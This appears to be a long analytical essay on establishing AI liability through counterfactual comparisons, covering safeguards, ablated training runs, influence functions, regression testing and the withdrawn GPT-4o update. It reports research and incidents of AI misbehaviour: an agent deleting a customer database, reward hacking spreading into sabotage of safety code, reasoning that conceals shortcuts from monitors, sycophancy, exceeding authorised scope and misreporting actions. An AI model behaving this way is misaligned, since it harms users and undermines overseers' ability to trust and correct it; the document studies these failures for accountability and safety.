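### A safeguard that looks obvious afterwards

Hindsight makes a missing safeguard look more obvious than it was. Even an unbiased reviewer faces a related problem because the developer had many safeguards to choose from. Suppose a developer can think of 2,000 safeguards, each of which would block one in 1,000 harmless requests. If their errors are independent, adopting them all would block 86% of harmless requests. A plaintiff therefore needs to show why the missing safeguard deserved priority before the failure, not only that it would have blocked few harmless requests.

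The Raine family has a fairly good answer. It says ChatGPT had followed the refusal rule for years, OpenAI was already ending conversations over copyright, and the moderation tool was flagging Adam's messages as he sent them. The complaint also cites an open letter from clinicians urging that ChatGPT tell suicidal users it is not human and refer them to a helpline. The letter is weaker evidence of what OpenAI should have known, because it came out five months after the death.

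Internal records could often show whether a developer considered a safeguard and why it decided against using it. Arnold & Porter advise companies to write down such reasons when they make the decision. But a plaintiff can also use a record of a rejected safeguard, and Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that only they can find.

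The Future of Life Institute's template is meant to counter this. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have counted against the developer. Inadequate testing would itself count towards a finding of defect. These rules would help more with dangers that outsiders already know to ask about than with those no one outside the company has thought of, which is why Ramakrishnan wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work in advance.

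An expert can also choose the safeguard after the failure, just as a lawyer can choose the rival model. For example, an instruction never to touch this customer's database would have prevented this failure, but it wouldn't protect any other customer. A fair test would try the safeguard on ordinary jobs and on similar failures that weren't used to choose it.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

A safeguard may block an action without preventing the harm. If a filter stops a conversation, the user may turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, and an agent that can't delete a volume may overwrite it instead. The filter may also do harm by driving away people whom the conversation was helping.

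In the invented example, suppose that each of the 95 conversations would have led to one injury, and that 40% of those users switch to another product and are injured anyway. The filter then prevents 57 injuries. If one in 1,000 of the 50,000 people it wrongly flags is injured because they lost a source of help, it also causes 50. The filter therefore prevents only seven more injuries than it causes, although its measured success rate is still 95%.

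This objection is serious for a design that simply ends the conversation, but weaker against the clinicians' proposal, which sends the user to trained people. Developers can also easily raise it without evidence, because they can no longer observe the users who leave. They could learn more by introducing the safeguard for some users before others and comparing outcomes in both groups, including how many users seek help. But with a harm as grave as suicide, there would be strong ethical objections to withholding a promising safeguard for an experiment.

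In a lawsuit over one death, the causal question is only whether the safeguard would probably have prevented that death, whereas a company deciding whether to install it has to consider all users. A filter with a net gain of seven could have saved the person whose family is suing and still be a poor choice overall. The court also has to consider the other users, because the alternative must be reasonable.

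### Which company should have added it

Each of the four companies involved in the PocketOS deletion could point to a safeguard that another had omitted. Suppose investigators replay the invented deletion with two safeguards: a confirmation step, which the developer could have built, and a key with narrower permissions, which the deployer could have issued.

| Safeguards in place | Deletions in 100 replays |
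|---|---|
| Neither | 30 |
| Developer's confirmation step | 2 |
| Deployer's narrower key | 3 |
| Both | 0 |

Unlike removing a single exposure at the asbestos mines, adding either company's safeguard would very probably have prevented the harm, so each omission passes the but-for test. The fact that the other's safeguard would almost certainly have been enough doesn't excuse either company.

Cost can then help decide who should pay. Sharkey recommends identifying the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could most easily have prevented or reduced the harm. In the US Supreme Court case *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a company made turbines to which another manufacturer's asbestos parts were later added. The Court held that the turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn, partly because it was often better placed to warn than the parts maker. By analogy, a model's developer may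 have to guard against dangers that arise only once a customer connects the model to other software.

A developer can often spread the cost of a safeguard over many customers. If the confirmation step costs $200,000 to build and 1,000 customers use the agent, it costs $200 per customer. If each customer would have to spend $500 checking its keys and limiting what they can do, the developer can avoid the failure more cheaply. The answer changes if the developer cannot tell which keys are dangerous, or if the customers need to limit their keys anyway.

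Under the Senate bill, a court would dismiss the deployer from a case if the developer was also a party and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A deployer that only gave the agent a key with too much access might therefore avoid liability, and would have less reason to issue a narrower one. The Future of Life Institute's template would let the injured person recover the full loss from any company whose conduct was a proximate cause, and the companies would divide it among themselves afterwards. It would also void contracts that make other companies cover a developer's liability. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility by mapping the causal links among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. It would treat a system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care people took.

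Responsibility is hardest to divide when one party builds a safeguard and leaves another to switch it on. OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raine suit, but the plaintiffs object in their complaint that the controls are optional and that parents have to find and activate them. In the invented case, if the confirmation step is off by default and only 10% of customers enable it, the average failure rate falls from 30% to 27.2%, compared with 2% if every customer enabled it. The developer could still say that it offered a safeguard that prevents 93% of failures. A plaintiff should therefore name the model with the safeguard on by default as the comparison model, and the developer would then have to justify leaving it off.

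## Comparing with a model trained differently

A confirmation step can stop the agent in the invented case from deleting a database even if nobody knows why it tries to. To find out why, the developer can repeat the training with one ingredient removed or changed (an ablated training run), then replay the failure with the new model. In this case, leaving out a suspect data set reduced the deletions from 30 in 100 replays to 12 in 100.

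A rival model that leaves the database alone proves that a safer model existed, but it differs from the deployed model in too many ways to show what went wrong in training. Retraining the deployed model with one training choice removed (an ablation) can show that the choice produced the behaviour, even if the retrained model would have been too poor to sell. That result helps a developer decide what to fix, and it helps a customer who alleges that the developer trained the agent on bad material. It is weaker evidence of fault, because fault also depends on what the developer had reason to suspect.

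### One change, several seeds

The developer trains a second model with the same architecture, settings and amount of training, but with one change, and gives both models the same tests. If the change is to remove data, the developer has to replace it, because otherwise the training would be shorter. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with and without texts related to biological threats. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

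The share of unsafe data in a training set can matter as much as the amount. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. With 96,000 unsafe images among 7.9 million, 20.6% of its test outputs were unsafe. With the same 96,000 among one million, 26.2% were. A developer who tests a suspect data set in a smaller training run should therefore keep that data set's share of the mixture the same as in the full run.

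Chance also affects the result. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in a random order, both set by a seed, so two runs of the same training procedure produce different models. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) compares two versions of a program that defends a simulated computer network, one trained with a change to the training procedure and one without it. Each version was trained on the same four seeds. For each seed, the two versions started with identical parameters and received the same scenarios. The paper treats the four seeds as the independent repetitions of the experiment.

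Suppose the invented developer trains five such pairs and replays the deletion 100 times with each model. The first pair is the deployed model and the retrained version from the original example.

| Seed | Deletions with the suspect data | Deletions without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 35 | 9 | 26 |
| 4 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| 5 | 31 | 13 | 18 |

The average difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 26. Pooling the 500 replays on each side and ignoring the seeds would give an interval of about 10 to 20, which is too narrow. Replaying the first pair 10,000 times wouldn't help, because it would only measure the gap between those two models more precisely. A developer who had happened to train only the second pair would probably have cleared the data set.

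Like the but-for test, an ablated run can also fail to reveal a cause when another cause is enough to produce the failure. Suppose two data sets each teach the agent to treat deletion as routine tidying. Removing either one might leave the failure rate near 30%, while removing both cuts it to 5%. A developer who ablated each data set separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The developer can also remove them together, but each additional data set to be tested doubles the number of combinations.

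### The hacking material left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot made a with-and-without comparison on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its training continued, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

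Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test that uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run arbitrary code despite its built-in defences. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81%.

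Allowing three attempts may hide part of the difference. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate on a single attempt would be about 54% with the material and 43% without it. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. K3 is safer by this measure, but it is not a matched control. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text. The score rose by 57 points from K3 to the version with the security material, and removing that material lowered it by only 9.5 points. Much of the remaining increase probably came from general improvements in coding, which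 Moonshot wanted to keep.

Removing the security material put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which it would otherwise have beaten. Moonshot measured 85.7% for V4.1-Flash. Because Moonshot removed the material from both stages together, the comparison can't show which stage mattered more.

### Filtering out biological knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* used much smaller models (6.9 billion parameters) but controlled the comparison more closely. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model from scratch. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version filtered the main training set the same way, but in the last part of training it passed flagged documents to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless.

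| Model | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strictest filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score about 25%. The filtered models did no better than that when they couldn't compare the answer options, and somewhat better when they could. The team trained four filtered models with different combinations of filters, and their multiple-choice scores ranged only from 34.0% to 36.8%. The gap is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one filtered run, although there was only one unfiltered model to compare them with.

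The choice of test also mattered. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the multiple-choice test, more than any model in the table. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The filtered models could still use the knowledge when it was in the prompt, so one with a search tool might give the same dangerous answer as an unfiltered model.

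### Knowledge and tendencies

Deleting a customer's database depends more on a model's tendencies than on its knowledge, and filtering may be less effective against tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as a willingness to write toxic text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

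Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and another on text with most of the material about AI removed. They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In each scenario, one action was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers or users would want, for example by avoiding shutdown. On the main set of questions, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text.

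Adding good examples had a larger effect. When artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of the training text, the misaligned share fell to 9% with no filtering. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. If the suspect data did contribute to the invented deletion, the best remedy might therefore be to keep the data and add examples of careful maintenance.

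### A misplaced penalty at Google

Developers sometimes change part of a model's training by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but this did not mean that the model took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

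An investigator who compared the two models' written reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty worked. The same mistake is possible in any replay with a retrained model, because retraining can change what a model writes about its actions as well as the actions themselves. Counting deletions in the restored database is safer than counting admissions in the transcript. Google uses the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

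An accidental difference between training runs is usually weaker evidence than a planned ablation, because the runs may also differ in other ways. But it can show the effect of a mistake that a developer would be reluctant to make on purpose in a large training run.

### A one-line change to the training prompt

A developer can also keep the data and rewards the same but change the instructions the model sees during training. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to study reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For instance, a coding model might make a program exit before its tests can fail.

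MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. An experiment that only prevented the cheating would have suggested that cheating leads to sabotage. The result with the changed prompt suggests a narrower cause, since cheating with permission led to much less sabotage.

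Tice and colleagues later tested whether their documents about well-behaved AI would also stop narrow training on bad behaviour from causing general misbehaviour. The documents did not, and the paper still lists inoculation prompting among the best available defences. But an inoculated model is a poor comparison if the failure under investigation was the cheating itself.

### Later training can hide or reverse the effect

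Later training can change the effect of earlier training data before a model is released. Tice and colleagues trained another model with extra documents about misbehaving AI, which raised its rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. They then gave all the models the same post-training, which included examples of how to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the model trained with the extra documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to correct.

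A customer's expert who tested the early models would therefore blame the documents, while a developer's expert who tested the finished models would conclude that the documents made the model safer. The finished models are the right comparison for deciding what would have happened to the customer.

Later training can also undo a benefit. Friedrich and colleagues found that removing all the unsafe images from an ordinary training collection cut the share of unsafe pictures the model generated from 20.6% to 16.6%. Further training on a small, entirely safe set of real images then raised the cleaned model's share by 8.7 points, the largest increase for any model trained at that scale. In Anthropic's experiment, standard safety training made the cheating model behave well in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. Replaying a deletion would have caught this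 misbehavior, which a set of chat questions would have missed.

A developer that stores a copy of the model after each stage of training can at least find out when a behaviour appeared, without retraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, uses this method to study agents that get stuck repeating themselves. Such loops occurred in 12.9% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 11.6% afterwards, but the share of turns inside them that exactly repeated the previous commands fell from 61.8% to 0.3%. This comparison narrows the search for a cause to one stage of training, although each stage has many components.

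### The cost of repeating the training

Each full run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 chip-hours, or five days on 128 high-end chips. The five pairs in the invented example would need ten such runs, which would cost about $313,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The resulting models would be far weaker than current commercial ones.

This is why many studies have few seeds or only one. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their training runs, which took about 20,000 chip-hours each. Their error bars come from rewording the questions, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. Tice and colleagues cite other research that found training to be surprisingly stable across seeds. Friedrich and colleagues repeated three of their image models with a second seed, and the results stayed within 0.4 points, which is small compared with the four-point effect of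 removing unsafe images. These findings don't show whether an agent's rare actions are equally stable.

Ablation takes much less compute if the suspect ingredient was added late, because the developer can restart from a copy of the model saved just before that. If the suspect data was there from the beginning, the developer has to start again. Late changes can also have large effects. When Tice and colleagues added their good examples only in a short extra stage at the end of initial training, the finished model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added examples throughout.

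Another way to save money is to train a small model as a stand-in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, examined how the effect of filtering varies with model size. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and filtered it out of the training data for models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 as much. The effect was weaker in smaller models, so an experiment using only small models would have underestimated the effect in larger ones.

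Small models may also be unable to do the task. Rathi and Radford's smaller models were too weak for the medical exam questions even without filtering, and Tice and colleagues used simple two-option questions because their models couldn't handle long tasks with tools. A model of that size would probably never get far enough in the invented maintenance job to delete anything. The developer would have to test a simpler behaviour and argue that it has the same cause as the deletion.

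### What else disappears with the data

Removing material from a model's training data can also remove something useful. In one test, O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98% of the documents about biological threats, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. The strictest filter lowered the general knowledge score by 1.7 points, and the milder one lowered it by 0.1. But general tests may miss more specialised losses, such as worse answers for someone who studies viruses.

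Moonshot faces a similar trade-off. It argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. But a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at helping defenders find them.

Another concern is that a model needs some knowledge of harmful material to recognise and refuse it. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. In their own experiment, the models with less medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model. The results may again differ because one concerns knowledge and the other tendencies, so neither settles what would happen with an agent that deletes files.

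### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions offer a much cheaper estimate of what removing a training example would do. They start from the finished model and calculate how its parameters would shift if the example had slightly less weight in training. For some measured output f, such as the log-probability of the command that deletes the database, the estimated effect of removing example z is:

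Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, n is the number of training examples, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The last term, ∇L(z, θ), gives the direction in which the example affects the parameters. H describes how the average loss curves as the parameters change, and its inverse shrinks the estimated shift in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrain the parameters. The first gradient, ∇f(θ), converts the shift into a change in the output. If the result is negative, the example made the deletion more likely.

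The estimates are most accurate for simple models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compared them with retraining for a small image classifier and found a correlation of 0.86. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates for neural networks often match retraining from scratch poorly. They more closely predict the effect of adjusting the finished model slightly while keeping most of its outputs the same.

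An investigator usually wants to know the effect of removing a whole data set, which is even harder to estimate. The simplest method adds up the estimates for the individual examples, so it misses cases where two examples teach the same thing and either would be enough. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that such sums often ranked groups of examples well but could be far from the true size of the effect. An investigator might therefore use them to identify the most suspicious data set without learning whether removing it would cut deletions by two points or by 18.

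Reinforcement learning adds another problem because the model produces much of its own training data. Removing an early example can change what the model does next, and so what it later learns from. *RL-IF* (2026) adapts influence functions to this setting and tests them on tasks such as controlling simulated walking robots, which are much simpler than the work of a commercial coding agent.

Influence estimates are more useful for choosing which ablation to run. Rathi and Radford drew on earlier estimates that individual tokens within one document can vary greatly in influence. They then retrained models and found that filtering single tokens removed as much medical ability as filtering whole documents, with less damage to knowledge of biology.

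### Who can run the test

Outsiders can usually replay a failure with a rival model or an added instruction, but to do an ablated run they need the original training data, the training recipe and a lot of computing power. Anyone can test the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro because its weights are open, but to check Moonshot's 9.5-point difference they would also need the version trained with the hacking material.

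Some outside evaluators have recently gained closer access to developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

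This kind of access is probably more useful for checking a developer's ablations than for running new ones. An evaluator could ask which versions the developer had already trained, how many seeds it used, and whether it left out unfavourable results. Redactions could still limit what a customer learns. If a report confirmed that a data set had raised the failure rate but omitted its contents, the customer would know that training contributed to the deletion but not whether the developer should have recognised the danger.

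## Comparing with the previous version

A customer who blames an update for a failure can test the claim without training a new model, because the previous version already exists. The developer built it, priced it and ran it for real customers until the update, so the developer can't object that the safer system was infeasible or too expensive. The developer could raise that objection if the comparison model were a rival's product or an ablated training run. The previous version also has a record of how it behaved in ordinary use, unlike a hypothetical ideal driver.

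Software engineers compare versions through regression testing. They run a saved collection of cases on the old and new versions and look for any that only the new version gets wrong. In an ordinary program, such a case usually leads them to a faulty piece of code. Language models are harder to update without side effects. Training reduces a model's errors on average, but as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out, this does not constrain what the model does on any particular case. Training a model to write better reports may also change how it handles databases.

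### What an update breaks and what it fixes

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied this problem in programs that classify images. They call a case a negative flip if the old version got it right and the new one gets it wrong. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) gives the formula for the negative flip rate, the share of all cases that are negative flips:

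NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[old_i = y_i and new_i ≠ y_i]

Here N is the number of cases, y_i is the right answer to case i, and old_i and new_i are the two versions' answers. The bracket is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A positive flip is a case that the update fixed.

Suppose a developer tests an update on 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 930 right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
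|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 4%. This can't be calculated from the gain of three percentage points alone, because 30 fixes with no new failures would produce the same gain as 100 fixes with 70 new failures.

The new version fails in 70 cases, 40 of which the old version handled correctly. An investigator who picks one of those failures at random and replays it with the old version has a 57% chance of seeing it avoided, even though the old version fails more often overall.

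*ELODI* (2022) found that negative flips typically include high-confidence mistakes as well as borderline cases, so a developer usually can't catch all the new failures by having a person check the answers the model is unsure of. Updates can also weaken a model's resistance to attack, which a test that uses only ordinary inputs would miss. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training* describes a robustness negative flip, in which an attacker can fool the new version on an input where the old version would have resisted the attack.

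### Whether one of the 40 was avoidable

Suppose one of the 40 new failures destroyed a customer's database. The customer can say that the old version handled this situation and was running the day before, and that the developer only had to leave it in place. The customer may also have relied on the old version, thinking separate backups were unnecessary because for months the agent had always asked before deleting anything.

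The developer can answer that keeping the old version would have prevented these 40 failures but caused 70 others. Over all 1,000 cases, pS is 0.07 and pC is 0.10, so pS − pC is −3 percentage points and the update was the safer policy. The developer may also have been unable to know which customers would be worse off. The hospital that reads brain scans with a more accurate AI system could make the same defence after missing a tumour.

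The customer and the developer are using the same test results, but the customer is looking at one situation and the developer at the whole range of work. In that one situation, the loss was avoidable relative to the previous version, by the definition of avoidable. Whether the developer should be criticized for it depends largely on whether it could have made the fixes without introducing the new failures.

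A developer can sometimes avoid most of the new failures and keep most of the fixes by using the two versions for different tasks. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases involve database maintenance, and these include 30 of the 40 new failures but only five of the 70 fixes. If the developer kept the old version for database work and used the new one for everything else, it would get 955 cases right, more than with either version alone. It would have to pay to maintain two versions, but it could hardly claim that it had to choose between 40 failures and 70. If the new failures were scattered among unrelated tasks, dividing the work this way wouldn't help, and the developer's defence would be much stronger.

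Counting cases also treats every failure as equally serious. If each of the 40 new failures destroys a database worth $50,000, and each of the 70 fixes prevents a $500 billing error, the update causes $2 million of losses and prevents $35,000.

### Flips without an update

A language model's output varies between runs, so a test case can pass on one run and fail on another even when nothing has changed. Evaluators therefore need to compare the old version with itself, applying a placebo replay to the whole set of tests.

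Suppose the old version always gets 850 of the 1,000 cases right, always gets 50 wrong, and gets each of the other 100 right half the time. On average it gets 900 right. If the developer runs it twice, about 25 cases will go from right to wrong and another 25 from wrong to right. So the 40 negative flips after the update should be compared with 25 rather than zero. If every case instead had the same 10% chance of failure on each run, about 90 cases would go from right to wrong, so an update with 40 negative flips would have fewer than a rerun of the old version.

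Running every case many times on both versions would solve this problem but may take too many runs. A smaller check is to rerun only the 40 flipped cases, perhaps 20 times on each version. If the old version fails a case about half the time, it never handled that case reliably. This check needs 1,600 runs instead of 40,000, but it misses any regressed case that the new version happened to pass the first time. For agents, it makes sense to count a case as a regression if the new version's failure rate exceeds the old version's by a stated margin.

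Failure rates in live use also change while the same model is in service. In OpenAI's records of ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour typically varied more within one model's period of use than from one model to the next, though the largest changes tended to come with a new model. System prompts also changed during each period, which complicates the comparison. A customer who notices more errors in the week after an update has some reason to suspect the update, but should first check how much the error rate varied in the weeks before it.

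### Training a new version to keep old successes

The simplest way to limit negative flips is to train the new version to imitate the old one, but this also teaches it the old version's mistakes. Yan and colleagues proposed Focal Distillation, which gives more weight to the cases the old version got right. They also found that using an ensemble (several networks whose outputs are combined) as the reference reduced negative flips further without making the new model less accurate. Ensembles take more compute to run, and *ELODI* describes an attempt to get the same benefit from a single model.

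*MUSCLE* (2024) applied the idea to language models. It addresses a common situation in which a business has adapted a general model to one task, and the developer then releases a better general model. Adapting the new model in the usual way gives better results overall but breaks some answers that customers depended on. *MUSCLE* instead trains a compatibility adapter, a set of parameters applied to the new general model. The old adapted model guides this training on the words and cases it already predicted correctly. *MUSCLE* measures success as the negative flip rate with the adapter minus the rate without it, so a negative number means the adapter helped.

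This approach suits tasks with a known right answer, such as multiple-choice questions. It is harder to apply to an agent that can finish a job in many acceptable ways, because a different sequence of commands is not necessarily a regression. It also has to be repeated for each task. OpenAI describes a more direct method in its accounts of recent models: test a candidate against its predecessor, then correct the candidate or hold it back.

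### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company's checks failed to stop the release.

The update had done well on most of its release tests. OpenAI's automated tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, "generally looked good". In an A/B test, the small group of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with people trying to misuse the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for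 model behaviour discouraged it.

The warning came from some of the expert testers, employees who talk at length with each new model before release. They said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the model because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

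The A/B tests had already compared the update with the previous version, and the update did better. One reason to distrust that result is that OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the update and as one of the measures in the tests, so the tests were likely to favour a model that had learned to please people. OpenAI believes that adding these ratings to the reward signals in training helped to weaken the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

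By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the problem reached a great many people even in a few days.

OpenAI's quick return to the old version is close to the best possible evidence that a safer alternative was feasible. It is harder to say how much OpenAI was to blame. The testers' unease was a vague warning, and a company that cancelled every update over such warnings would release few of them. OpenAI can be criticized more strongly for not testing for sycophancy, because it already knew about the risk and could have measured sycophancy in both versions before release.

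Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat issues such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It added sycophancy to its release tests, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let users opt in to testing some models early and giving feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. These announcements matter to anyone investigating a failure, because customers who don't know about an update are unlikely to ask for a comparison with the previous version.

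### Rerunning past conversations before a release

A test for sycophancy would have caught the GPT-4o problem, but it won't catch unexpected problems of other kinds. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried a broader method, called deployment simulation, in which the candidate model writes the next reply in real conversations with an older model. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and other models count the known kinds. After a release, the developer can repeat the count on live conversations and check how well the first count predicted the second.

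The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. The researchers fixed their main predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from live use, although they had improved the method after that model's release.

The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got the direction right in seven.

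Predicting the rate itself was harder. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions with a simple guess that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous version had.

| Kinds of misbehaviour | Number tracked | Simulation more accurate than the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 11 | 8 |
| Rate changed by less | 9 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 11 |

Over all 20 kinds, the simulation was not significantly better than the guess. This is partly because many rates hardly changed between versions, so the guess was nearly right and even small errors could make the simulation less accurate than the guess. Developers mostly need warning of large changes, and the simulation usually predicted those better than the guess did, though there were only 11 such cases.

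The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. However, the behaviour had first appeared with the earlier GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations for that model found it. OpenAI could therefore have discovered calculator hacking before releasing GPT-5.1.

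Simulations are likely to miss rare failures. If a catastrophe occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. The ChatGPT study also left out business accounts and coding agents, so it would not have covered a system like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. Williams and colleagues separately tested simulated tools on coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses such sessions to forecast misaligned behaviour.

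Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection recorded in 2023 and 2024, to predict which of two models would misbehave less. They were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions from WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations.

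These forecasts matter for assigning blame as well as for safety. If a developer's simulation predicts that a candidate model will deceive users more often than its predecessor, the developer can't later say it had no reason to expect this. It may still have good reasons to release the model, but it will have to explain them.

### Fewer improper actions, more omissions

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within the scope a user had authorised and one of reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was too ready to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the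 Bar'*). OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite doubts about its behaviour, but it cancelled this release because the model behaved worse than the previous version.

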